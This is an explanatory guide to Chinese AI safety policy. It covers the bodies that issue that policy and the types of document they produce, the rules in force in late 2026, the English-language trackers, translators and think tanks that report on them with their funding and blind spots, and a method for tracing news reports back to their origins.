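# Sources on Chinese AI safety policy and how to cross-check them

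## Who makes Chinese AI safety policy, and in what kinds of document

Chinese AI safety policy is the body of laws, rules, technical standards and official statements through which the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese state try to limit the harm artificial intelligence can do. It covers more than "AI safety" usually does in English, partly because the Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety and security. It includes politically unwelcome chatbot answers, fraud with cloned voices and children's attachment to AI companions. It also increasingly includes frontier AI risks, meaning severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of human control.

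Most people outside China never read Chinese AI safety policy documents. They rely on intermediaries (analysts, institutes, translators and news outlets) to tell them what a Chinese source contains. To check an intermediary, a reader has to go back to the primary source, meaning the document, speech record or dataset that the body concerned issued. The reader therefore needs to know which bodies issue what, and how much authority each kind of document carries.

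### The issuing bodies

*Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, maps the bureaucracy as of mid-2026, when Washington and Beijing had just agreed to hold talks on AI. Sheehan warns that parts of his map are informed speculation, because outsiders can barely see the turf wars inside the system. The broad layout is less doubtful. The Party leadership sets direction through speeches, Central Committee decisions and Party commissions that stand over the ministries. The State Council, China's cabinet, has issued the big development plans: the 2017 plan for "new generation" AI and the 2025 "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. The National People's Congress, the legislature, passes laws, but the ministries and agencies below these bodies have issued almost all the actual regulations on AI.

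The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, is the agency that comes up most often. It has led the writing and enforcement of the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It also serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which puts it close to the top leadership. According to Sheehan, the CAC focused mostly on political content until about two years ago, and has since widened its focus to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and autonomous agents.

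The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy among the ministries, though nobody announced this role. One public sign of it is that the NDRC is listed second among the signatories of the 2023 generative AI rules, after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, treat the order of signatories as a partial measure of bureaucratic rank.

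The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees AI in industry, co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the early plans and ethics principles, but since a reorganisation in 2023 it has mainly advised the Party leadership and funded research. For example, it started the push for mandatory ethics reviews, but MIIT took the lead once the idea became a regulation. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls. On 16 October 2026, it and the science ministry published a draft catalogue that would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict 26 others, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) put the number of AI technologies at 23.

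The organisations that do the technical work sit under the ministries, and they matter more on frontier AI risks than their rank suggests. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, formally belongs to the Standardization Administration, though Sheehan groups it with the CAC's subordinate bodies. Its new working group on AI safety held its first meeting in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), a newsletter issue from a Beijing social enterprise, reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed research laboratory Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the group, and that the vice-chairs come from the cybersecurity coordination centre CNCERT, a police research institute, a state security-testing centre and CAICT.

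The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, writes about AI models and tests them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reported that CAICT had invited companies to register for safety assessments in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results to follow. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that China presents abroad as its counterpart to national AI safety institutes.

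### The ladder of documents

In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Ng sorted the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The fuller list below runs from the greatest legal force to the least.

| Type | Chinese name | Who issues it | Does it bind? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 法律 (falü) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI since January 2026 |
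| Administrative regulation | 行政法规 (xingzheng fagui) | State Council | Yes | No general AI regulation; the nearest is the 2000 measures on internet information services, now under revision |
| Departmental rule | 部门规章 (bumen guizhang) | CAC and ministries, often jointly | Yes, within the issuers' remit | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Normative document | 规范性文件 (guifanxing wenjian) | State Council, ministries, CAC | Directs lower agencies; weaker legal footing against companies | Guiding opinions on algorithm governance, 2021 |
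| Standard | 标准 (biaozhun) | Standardization Administration; committees such as TC260 draft | Mandatory standards (GB) do; recommended ones (GB/T) do not by themselves | Basic security requirements for generative AI services, 2025 |
| Framework | 框架 (kuangjia) | TC260, with CAC guidance | No | AI Safety Governance Framework, version 3.0, September 2026 |
| White paper | 白皮书 (baipishu) | State Council's information office; also institutes such as CAICT | No | Government white paper on arms control, 2025, with a passage on AI |
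| Expert draft | 专家建议稿 (zhuanjia jianyigao) | Scholars | No; no official standing | Nanjing University's "AI Basic Law 1.0", April 2026 |
| Speech | 讲话 (jianghua) | Party and state leaders | No legal force; strong political force | Xi Jinping at the World AI Conference, July 2026 |

Ranking these documents by political weight gives a different order. A speech by Xi does not bind companies, but no ministry will write a rule that contradicts it. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* recounts that the NDRC released an eight-point action plan alongside Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Party decisions carry similar weight. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of senior Party officials that sets economic and social direction, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Ng called this one of the strongest public signals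 that China's top leaders were concerned, but added that nobody yet knew how officials would carry it out.

The second level, cabinet regulations, contains very little on AI. The 2000 measures on internet information services cover websites and online platforms generally. A second round of public comment on their revision opened on 3 July 2026, with a deadline of 2 August. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s notice, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), divides responsibility among agencies in its fourth article: the CAC coordinates and polices content, the telecoms authority (MIIT) controls market access, the police handle cybercrime, and the state security organs deal with threats to national security.

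Standards and frameworks, which sit lower in the hierarchy, have no legal force of their own but still shape what companies do. Providers of generative AI services must assess their own safety before they register, and Ng found that these assessments largely followed a technical document that TC260 had published in February 2024. After further drafts, that document became a national recommended standard in 2025. TC260's governance framework is a step further from binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described its second version as non-binding but a possible preview of standards and perhaps regulations. Later events fit that reading fairly well. The second version, published in September 2025, contained a scheme for grading AI risks. In April 2026 TC260 listed the classification and grading of AI applications among its priorities, and China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification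 and Grading Standard* (2026) reported that a draft standard on the subject was out by July. One case does not prove that every item in a framework will become a standard, and some of the frontier-risk material may well remain only in the framework.

Court guidance and the policies of provinces and cities do not fit neatly into the hierarchy of documents. In 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on liability for AI, under which providers of generative AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault (Yablonskaya 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). Ng counted six provincial jurisdictions with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence by 2024, mostly to promote development, and noted that the central government has long tested policies locally before adopting them nationwide.

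### How a rule usually travels

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes the making of AI regulation as a funnel with four layers. First, something changes in the world, such as a new technology or a public scandal. Party ideology, especially Xi's stated priorities, then determines whether the change counts as a problem and what kind. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over remedies, and finally the bureaucracy writes a text. Ideas move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan found that most of the work on AI rules happened in the last two.

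The rule on recommendation algorithms illustrates the whole policymaking process. It began in 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because software rather than editors chose what people read. While officials and scholars discussed a remedy, academics and journalists documented how delivery platforms' algorithms drove couriers into dangerous work, and the rule came to include protections for workers. In December 2020 a Central Committee document called for measures on recommendation algorithms. The CAC published a draft in August 2021 and issued the final version with three other agencies on 31 December.

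Outsiders can follow the debate over a regulation at the draft stage. According to Sheehan, the CAC writes the draft, often with experts from other ministries' think tanks, and has those ministries co-sign the final text. Its April 2023 draft on generative AI would have required training data and chatbot output to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. Scholars held roundtables and proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the July version was much milder.

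Three years later, this still holds up quite well for the passage from draft to final text. The CAC published a draft rule on AI companions in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compared the two. The draft covered all human-like AI, but the final text covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction. The draft also required a human to take over the conversation when a user talked of suicide, whereas the final text requires providers to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Protection for children became stricter, with a complete ban on virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. Concordia had expected the CAC to drop requirements that companies could not meet at scale. MIIT's rules on ethics review changed much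 less between draft and final text, and one change made them stricter. The draft had asked institutions to set up ethics committees only where conditions permitted, and the final version dropped that allowance.

The role of scholars is harder to judge. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written when the second framework appeared, argued that academic debate now had limited influence on policy. It also argued that the CAC was working through TC260 and was in no hurry to issue new binding rules, though the companion rule has since weakened that last claim. The article may still be right about scholars, because concessions that suit companies could come from corporate lobbying alone, and the published texts do not record who asked for them.

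Sheehan's 2023 forecast that a draft of a comprehensive AI law could appear in late 2023 or 2024 has fared worst. No draft had appeared by the time Legal 500 published *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* in 2026, although the publication lists AI legislation in the legislature's work plans for both 2025 and 2026. In *China x AI Reference list*, Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) interpreted the latest plan at the time as showing no intention to draft an AI law in 2025. Both sources can be right if the plans include AI legislation as a subject for study. Chambers, a legal directory, describes research into a unified law alongside a turn towards existing legislation, which is consistent with this explanation.

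The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a new Article 20, which commits the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* interprets the article as a policy signal that puts no new duties on developers. Legal 500 agrees that it creates no detailed obligations, but considers it a legal basis for later AI rules.

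### The rules in force in late 2026

Only a few main national rules on AI are now in force. The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and those on deep synthesis, the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, in January 2023. The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023 and the labelling rules for AI-generated content in September 2025, dates that Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) also gives. The AI article of the Cybersecurity Law has applied since 1 January 2026. MIIT and nine other institutions issued the final measures on AI ethics review on 2 April 2026. The newest rules, the measures on AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. They also require safety assessments and algorithm filings, according to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026), a news report from that day. General laws on data and personal information apply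 to AI companies too. The October 2026 export catalogue was published as a draft, so it is not one of the rules in force.

Intermediaries often date the same rule differently. Sheehan's paper dates the algorithm provisions to 2021, when they were issued, while Singer and Sheehan's paper dates them to 2022, when they took effect. Anyone counting Chinese AI rules from several English sources can easily count that one twice.

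### Why outsiders depend on intermediaries

Readers need fairly specialised Chinese to manage without intermediaries. Wagner and colleagues, who compiled their reading list for newcomers, warn that machine translation cannot convey why an official text uses one term rather than another, and that the government's own English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese in important ways. They add that the field is hard to understand even for people who know Chinese well and have spent years in the country.

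The documents also come from many sources at once. Within nine days in April 2026, MIIT and its partners issued the ethics review measures, TC260 published its priorities for the year, law scholars in Nanjing released their draft AI law, and the CAC finalised the companion rule. TC260's report on AI agents, from the same spring, is 90 pages long. Few people can keep up with this alongside another job, and even the newsletters barely can. The archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists four regular briefs in September and October 2026 alone, on subjects from the third governance framework to the export controls.

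Access is the remaining obstacle. Some official websites block visitors from abroad, and some documents never go online. Some information may not be in any document. Sheehan has heard that a vice-chair of the NDRC leads a working group on AI policy across the government, but cannot confirm it.

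## Who reports on Chinese AI safety policy, and what each source is good for

The intermediaries who fill this gap do different jobs. Trackers summarise new documents every couple of weeks, but rarely in depth. Translators put whole texts into English. Think tanks are usually slower and can spend months on one question. Reporters find out what officials have discussed but not published.

### Trackers

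Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, is probably the fullest running account in English of what Chinese officials, companies and scientists are doing about frontier AI risks. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad sign most of the 2026 issues. Policy items cover background, content and implications in that order, so readers can see where Concordia's interpretation begins. *AI Safety in China #1*, from 2023, links to both the English and Chinese versions of the speeches and draft law it discusses.

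They also planned an issue about every two weeks, but have not always kept to that schedule. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* covered a three-month backlog in early 2025. The 31 numbered issues up to October 2026 average about one every five or six weeks, though the pace that autumn was much faster. The annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, is a better starting point for newcomers because it puts a year of rules, standards and diplomacy in one document. The 2026 edition came out on 14 July with an interactive website.

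By its own description, Concordia AI's newsletter concentrates on extreme risks from frontier models, and it gives less attention to censorship. For example, when it covered the April 2026 rule on AI companions, it listed a ban on content that might lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour among the stronger protections for children. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, read the same ban differently in *AI Under Heaven—01*, the first issue of a newsletter ASPI began in July 2026. Colville argued that "unsafe behaviour" in Chinese regulations can also mean support for independent journalism or civil society, and pointed to another ban on content that endangers national security. Colville gave no case of officials applying the rule to minors in that way, and Concordia was mainly listing what had changed since the draft. Still, the two accounts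 would leave readers with fairly different ideas of the rule.

The China AI Bulletin is a broad fortnightly briefing from the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a US non-profit that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks. According to SAIF's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, its staff read Chinese-language government filings, standards, company releases and industry news, and report on new models, safety research, domestic rules, diplomacy, and chips and trade. This makes it useful for following safety standards and export controls together. The editors choose items for people who work on international coordination and competition, so purely domestic matters, such as a court ruling on liability, probably get less coverage.

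Geopolitechs is a newsletter by Patrick Zhang, who spent 11 years in the Chinese Foreign Ministry and led China's international negotiations on rules for cyberspace until 2021. In *About Geotechnopolitics* (another name for the same publication), Zhang describes it as a personal project alongside a job at a global technology company. He publishes quickly, and his analysis of the first AI Safety Governance Framework appeared on 9 September 2024, the day the CAC released it. For the second version a year later, he printed the CAC's announcement in English and linked to the official page that carries the framework in Chinese and English.

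The drawback is that Geopolitechs mixes translation, explanation and forecasts in one article. In its piece on the second framework, it predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Twenty-nine countries founded that organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026. But Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month for the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, described a body with quite a different job from a safety institute's. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he called it an infrastructure and capacity-building initiative for developing countries.

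### Translators

A translation lets readers see what an analyst left out. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has built the ChinAI newsletter around this idea. Ding calls it "(sometimes) weekly", and readers vote on what to translate next, so the topics reflect their interests rather than the policy calendar. For the issue on CAICT's 2026 safety tests, Ding found little detail in the official announcement, so he translated a 40-page research report that CAICT had published in November 2025.

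That report gave results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, two of which CAICT rated high-risk. Ding also noticed that CAICT had anonymised most of the results it reported, a detail that a short summary could easily have left out. In the same issue of ChinAI, Ding withdrew his earlier conclusion that CAICT's safety benchmark had shrunk, because he had missed its detailed tests of coding models. His public correction is a good sign, but it also shows that a specialist who reads Chinese can overlook something already in print.

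The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has a much larger collection. CSET's *2023 Annual Report* counts more than 500 translations of original sources and mentions Scout, a tool for finding Chinese technology news. The collection is a good place to start looking for an older plan or an ethics code, but the date on each text matters. For example, CSET translated an early draft of the security requirements for generative AI, which differs from the final standard, so it would be wrong to quote that translation as the current text.

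China Law Translate is the obvious source for laws and binding rules. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center founded the site, which The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025) describes as a site of open-source translations and analysis. An older interview, China Law & Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?*, explains that volunteers do much of the translating. Daum also compares texts, and in 2023 he set out the differences between the draft and final rules on generative AI. The site is more a library than a news service, so it is most useful to readers who already know which rule to look for.

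DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, now serves mainly as an archive. It published a full translation of the 2017 AI plan and, in 2023, an English version of a scholars' draft AI law with comments from invited experts. The *DigiChina Update* page on Reletter, a newsletter directory, showed recent issues that were already a year or more old. The project has not stopped, though. One year after DeepSeek's breakthrough, it and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI released *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run).

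### Think tanks

Think tanks are most useful for finding out who is behind a policy and why it appeared. For example, very little was public about CnAISDA when it launched in February 2025. Four months later, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) published *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* for the Carnegie Endowment, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. They found that the association's listed telephone number and address were both at Tsinghua University. Its leaders said they had the government's support, which Singer and colleagues considered credible, though they wrote that the exact relationship remained unclear.

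Carnegie's China AI Initiative generally draws on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. This approach is slow. Its interviews also overrepresent people who are willing to talk to foreigners, and in this field those are often the people who most want international cooperation. Scott Singer, who co-directs the initiative, takes part in that cooperation himself. Carnegie credits Singer and Munga (2026) on its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a global review of research on AI risks.

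The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis relies even more on conversation. Its report from the Shanghai conference includes much that no document would show. For example, contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. But most of these contacts are unnamed, so readers cannot follow up with them. Graylin does label his own judgments, which helps. What people say at a conference also depends on what they want from their listener. Several told Graylin that American chip restrictions made Chinese models less safe because labs had less computing power left for testing. That may be true, but a Chinese company that wanted more chips would have a reason to say it even if it weren't.

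The *China Brief* of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, is easier to check. In its August 2026 article on open-weight models, Sunny Cheung and Shijie Wang print the key Chinese phrases beside their English versions and give a dated source for nearly every claim. But the headline overstates the evidence when it says that Beijing "signals" tiered governance, meaning stricter controls on more capable models. Cheung and Wang write in their conclusion that legal scholars and Party media are still discussing the idea and that it has not reached legislation.

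ASPI's newsletter is quicker and more informal. Each item ends with a short paragraph headed "So What?". Colville covered Chinese AI for two years at the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese state media, before joining ASPI, and is at his best on the history of official slogans. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, is stronger on industrial policy and research funding, such as why Beijing wants AI in factories, than on safety rules, such as what a new TC260 standard requires.

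The July 2026 conference gives some idea of how quickly these organisations publish. Xi spoke on 17 July, Colville's first issue came out the following week, Concordia's special edition on 28 July, and the *China Brief* article on 13 August.

### Consultancies, podcasts and the press

Trivium China sells policy analysis to businesses, so its best work is behind a paywall, but its free podcasts give a sense of its analysis. In an episode on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its analysts described the state as balancing how competitive Chinese models are, how dangerous they are for cybersecurity, and how far the state can control them. This is a helpful way to organise the news, but it is an inference about what officials think, and a listener cannot easily trace it back to the source documents.

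ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast that Jordan Schneider founded and edits with a small team of researchers. It is most useful for its on-the-record interviews. Jamestown, for instance, cited ChinaTalk for a Zhipu director's explanation that the company publishes its models because Americans would not otherwise accept a Chinese company's paid service. ChinaTalk also covers chips, war and US politics, so readers cannot count on it to mention every new rule.

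Reuters and the Financial Times can report a policy before any text is available. According to Graylin and colleagues, both reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. At the time, the heads of Chinese labs were telling Graylin in Shanghai that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models. Graylin suggested that the labs did not yet know, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded. The draft export catalogue followed in October. Such early reports usually rely on anonymous sources, and a policy under discussion may change or never appear.

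Caixin in Beijing, Yicai in Shanghai and the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong are closer to the companies and officials concerned. They are good for finding out that a ministry has published something and how Chinese businesses have reacted. All three work under Chinese or Hong Kong security law, and none is a good source on disputes within the leadership.

### State media

Xinhua is the state news agency, the People's Daily is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and the Global Times belongs to the People's Daily. They are nearly primary sources for the text of a speech or the official account of a meeting because they speak for the issuer, but they are weak on criticism for the same reason. ASPI's Colville recounts that state outlets covered the Shanghai conference heavily and stressed openness, safety and inclusiveness. A People's Daily column compared the development of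 AI to a symphony.

State media also publish arguments on questions the leadership has not settled. When law scholars in Nanjing released their draft AI law in April 2026, two articles in state media argued that conditions that year were "not ripe" for a single law, according to Concordia AI. In late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the idea of tiered controls on open models to a general audience. None of these pieces amounts to a decision. An official readout or an unsigned editorial is generally better evidence of the official line than a signed piece by a scholar, even when both appear in the same newspaper. The Global Times is a less reliable guide, because much of what it publishes is opinion written for effect.

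### Money, access and other stakes

Nearly all these organisations have an interest in what their readers conclude. Concordia needs access to the people it writes about. In a 2023 statement, it described itself as independent, with no government or political funding, but did not name its funders. In spring 2026 it joined TC260's working group on AI safety. It announced this at the end of a newsletter issue, several items after an article on TC260's study of AI agents. It has also run forums alongside the World AI Conference. An organisation in this position would find it hard to accuse a regulator of bad faith.

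That does not make Concordia AI a mouthpiece, and it seems fairly free to criticise companies. Its archive includes a May 2026 report that safety against loss of control was stagnating and an August report that risk indices had risen severalfold, both based on its own testing of models. Any caution would show in what it says about ministries. Carnegie's interviewers and the Asia Society's conference visitors also need access, because they have to get visas and want the same people to talk to them next year.

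Government money is easier to measure. ASPI's *2023–24 Annual Report* (2025) shows revenue of about 12.2 million Australian dollars, of which 33 per cent was core funding from the Department of Defence, 29 per cent came from other federal agencies, 14 per cent from foreign governments and 3.6 per cent from defence industries. ASPI's *Opening Statement* to a parliamentary committee acknowledged that the defence department was the institute's largest funder and pointed out that few think tanks disclose all their income. This is fair, and ASPI looks more compromised than some other think tanks partly because it discloses more about its funding.

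MERICS had a budget of just under 4 million euros in 2024, and Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, supplied 52.6 per cent of it. MERICS's *Transparency* page also lists several German ministries, the European Commission and two British government departments among its funders. Its 56 members, 24 of them in the private sector, paid about 240,000 euros, or 6 per cent of the budget, for privileged access to its experts. MERICS says that clients and members have no influence over its findings.

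Organisations that look separate can share a donor. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that treats risks from advanced AI as a priority, is the only donor in the top band of CSET's *Funding Policy*, at 10 million dollars or more. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants totalling 1,167,513 dollars to SAIF, the publisher of the China AI Bulletin. ChinaTalk lists past grants from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's name since 2025. A reader who sees CSET, the Bulletin and ChinaTalk all treat the same risk as important should remember this shared donor. Even if the donor didn't ask for any particular finding, its grants determine which questions have staff to work on them.

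American AI companies and their owners fund some of this work too. CSET's donors include Google.org, Apple and the Musk Foundation, and ChinaTalk has taken a grant from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. ChinaTalk also sells advertising and tells advertisers that White House officials read it.

SAIF has a different kind of stake. The Packard Foundation, an American charity, gave it $450,000 over 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Such dialogues, like campaigns for an AI treaty, make sense only if Beijing might cooperate. A defence institute's work seems more urgent if Beijing is a threat, and a consultancy's clients renew when Chinese policy looks important and hard to follow.

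Employers and owners matter as well. Zhang does not name the technology company he works for, so readers cannot tell when an article concerns its business. Alibaba, which builds AI models and lobbies on AI policy, bought the South China Morning Post in 2016. Shanghai's state-owned media group owns Yicai.

The field is also small, and people move around in it. SAIF's director previously worked at Trivium and MERICS, according to the profile *Fynn Heide* from FAR.AI, a research organisation that once housed SAIF. Paul Triolo, who wrote part of the Asia Society's report from Shanghai, helped translate the 2017 AI plan for DigiChina. Graham Webster of DigiChina earlier ran unofficial US–China dialogues at the Yale centre where Daum works, according to DigiChina's *Graham Webster*. This experience is valuable, but it also means that several organisations may share assumptions and contacts.

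Sources with a stake are still worth using. Their stake mainly shows which way they are likely to err, so statements that go against it deserve extra weight. Colville works for an institute with defence funding, yet conceded that the harms the companion rule targets are real problems for chatbots everywhere. Graylin favours engagement with Beijing, but judged that American chip controls do hurt Chinese labs and that the labs have not fully got around them.

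### The sources side by side

| Source | Who writes it, and where | Who pays | Link to the Chinese? | How often | Tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Wagner, Lindblad and colleagues; Beijing | Not governments, it states; names no funders in its 2023 statement | Yes, often with English too | About fortnightly in autumn 2026; annual report | Censorship; criticism of regulators |
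| China AI Bulletin (Safe AI Forum) | SAIF staff; US non-profit | Open Philanthropy, Packard Foundation | Works from Chinese sources | Fortnightly | Purely domestic matters |
| Geopolitechs | Patrick Zhang, former Chinese diplomat | Personal project; day job at a technology company | Yes | Irregular, sometimes same day | A clear line between translation and opinion |
| ChinAI | Jeffrey Ding; Washington | Readers | Full translations | "(Sometimes) weekly" | Whatever readers did not vote for |
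| DigiChina | Webster and others; Stanford | University project | Translations | Now rare | Recent rules |
| CSET | Staff of more than 60 in 2023; Georgetown | Open Philanthropy, other foundations, technology donors | Translations | As documents appear | Later versions of drafts it has translated |
| China Law Translate | Jeremy Daum and volunteers; US | Daum has a post at Yale; volunteers give their time | Translations | As laws appear | Which rules matter most |
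| Carnegie China AI Initiative | Singer, Sheehan and others; Washington | Endowment and donors | In the notes | A few long papers a year | This month's news |
| MERICS | Research staff; Germany | Stiftung Mercator, governments, members | Varies | Regular reports | Detail on safety standards |
| Asia Society | Visiting experts; New York | Donors | Seldom | Around events | Names of its contacts |
| Jamestown Foundation | Cheung, Wang and others; Washington | Donors | Yes, with key phrases in Chinese | Several weeks after an event | Benign explanations of Beijing's motives |
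| ASPI | Alex Colville; Australia | Mostly Australian and foreign governments | Some Chinese terms | New in July 2026 | Technical safety work in China |
| Trivium China | Consultants | Business clients | Not in podcasts | Frequent | The evidence behind its free summaries |
| ChinaTalk | Schneider and a small team; US | Grants, sponsors, advertising, subscribers | Varies | Frequent | Routine regulation |
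| Reuters, Financial Times | Reporters in several countries | Subscribers and clients | Rarely | Daily | Legal detail; names of informants |
| Caixin, Yicai, South China Morning Post | Reporters in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong | Subscribers, advertisers, owners | Rarely in English editions | Daily | Disputes within the leadership |
| Xinhua, People's Daily, Global Times | State and Party journalists; Beijing | The Party and the state | Often are the original | Daily | Criticism, failure, dissent |

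The entries on what a source leaves out are judgments about its usual output, and any single article may be better or worse. *China Brief*, for example, gives both commercial and strategic reasons for publishing models.

### Working sets for three readers

A reader with an hour a month can read Concordia's latest brief and skim the takeaways of the one before it, which should take about 40 minutes. The rest can go to one article from Jamestown or ASPI, because their funders and their view of Beijing differ from Concordia's. Once a year, the whole hour can go to *State of AI Safety in China* instead. This reading covers the main rules and frameworks with a delay of a few weeks, but misses most of what happens to chips and trade and nearly everything officials discuss before they publish. It also gives no practice in reading the documents themselves, so the reader has to trust Concordia's account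 of what a rule contains.

A reader with an hour a week can spend about 20 minutes on Concordia or the China AI Bulletin, alternating between them. Another 20 can go to reading part of a Chinese document in English, usually the latest ChinAI translation, or China Law Translate when a new rule has come out. The rest can go to Reuters and Financial Times reports on what ministries are considering, with Jamestown or ASPI replacing the news once a month. A long Carnegie paper is worth a week's other reading. None of these sources systematically covers local policy or how officials apply the rules. Agreement between Concordia and the Bulletin may also give false comfort, because both exist to reduce extreme AI risks and will tend to pick the same stories.

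An adviser who has to brief a minister tomorrow can start with the Chinese ministry's own notice, or Xinhua's report of it, and record the exact title, the issuer, the date and whether it is a draft. Newsletters may not have covered the event yet. For example, Concordia's explanation of the October export controls came out 13 days after the draft. The adviser can then look for an English text on Geopolitechs or China Law Translate, and check whether Concordia covered an earlier version, since the changes are often the most informative part. Reuters or the Financial Times will show what else may be coming. It also helps to read one analyst who is likely to be suspicious of Beijing and one who is likely to want cooperation, and to tell the minister where they differ.

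The briefing should separate the text's provisions from analysts' inferences and mark any claim that relies on unnamed officials. It will still lack a careful check of the translation and evidence of whether companies follow the document, because nobody can supply either overnight.

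## Tracing a report to its origin and counting independent sources

A dozen news sites can carry the same story about Chinese AI policy on the same day and all rely on one official. To judge how much to trust the story, a reader has to find out where it started and whether an independent source confirms it. Readers can do much of this work without knowing Chinese.

### The procedure

1. Write the claim down as one sentence: who did what, when, and how far the matter has got. Officials may have discussed a step, agreed on it, begun it or finished it, and reports often blur these stages.
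2. Find the earliest dated account. Searching for an unusual phrase or figure usually works better than searching for the topic. Check the time zone, and whether the page has a later "updated" time.
3. Note what that account rests on: a published text, a named official, an unnamed informant or another outlet.
4. Follow each later account back in the same way, until it leads to the earliest one or to a different origin.
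5. Count the origins that remain. Two accounts are independent only if neither got the claim from the other and they do not share an informant.

The fourth step often turns up copies that look like separate reports. On 10 November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke in New York about planned AI talks with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covered the speech, and so did *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) on the website ChinaTechNews. ChinaTechNews credits its own staff, but its story has the same publication time as the Straits Times version, to the second, and links to other articles in that newspaper. The Straits Times page has a tag in its code that seems to mark the text as someone else's, so a news agency probably wrote it. Both articles rest on Bessent's prepared remarks, so they count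 as one origin.

Unnamed informants make independent sources harder to count. Outsiders cannot easily tell, for example, whether Reuters and the Financial Times had the same informant for their July 2026 reports on export controls. It is safer to count such reports as one origin until there is a reason to separate them.

### What a copy is worth

The number of articles is a poor guide to whether a rumour is true, as a made-up example helps to show. Suppose 500 rumours about Chinese AI policy circulate and 100 of them are true. Before reading anything else, a reader should give each rumour a 20% chance of being true. Now suppose a newspaper prints 40 of the 100 true rumours and 40 of the 400 false ones. It prints 40% of the true rumours and 10% of the false ones, so a true rumour is four times as likely to appear there as a false one. Half of the 80 rumours it prints are true, so a reader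 who sees one there should raise their belief from 20% to 50%.

Now suppose ten websites rewrite everything this newspaper prints. They repeat the same 80 rumours, of which 40 are true, so a rumour that appears on all ten is still only 50% likely to be true. A second newspaper with the same record but its own informants is much more useful. It prints 16 of the 40 true rumours and 4 of the 40 false ones, so 80% of the 20 rumours that both newspapers print are true.

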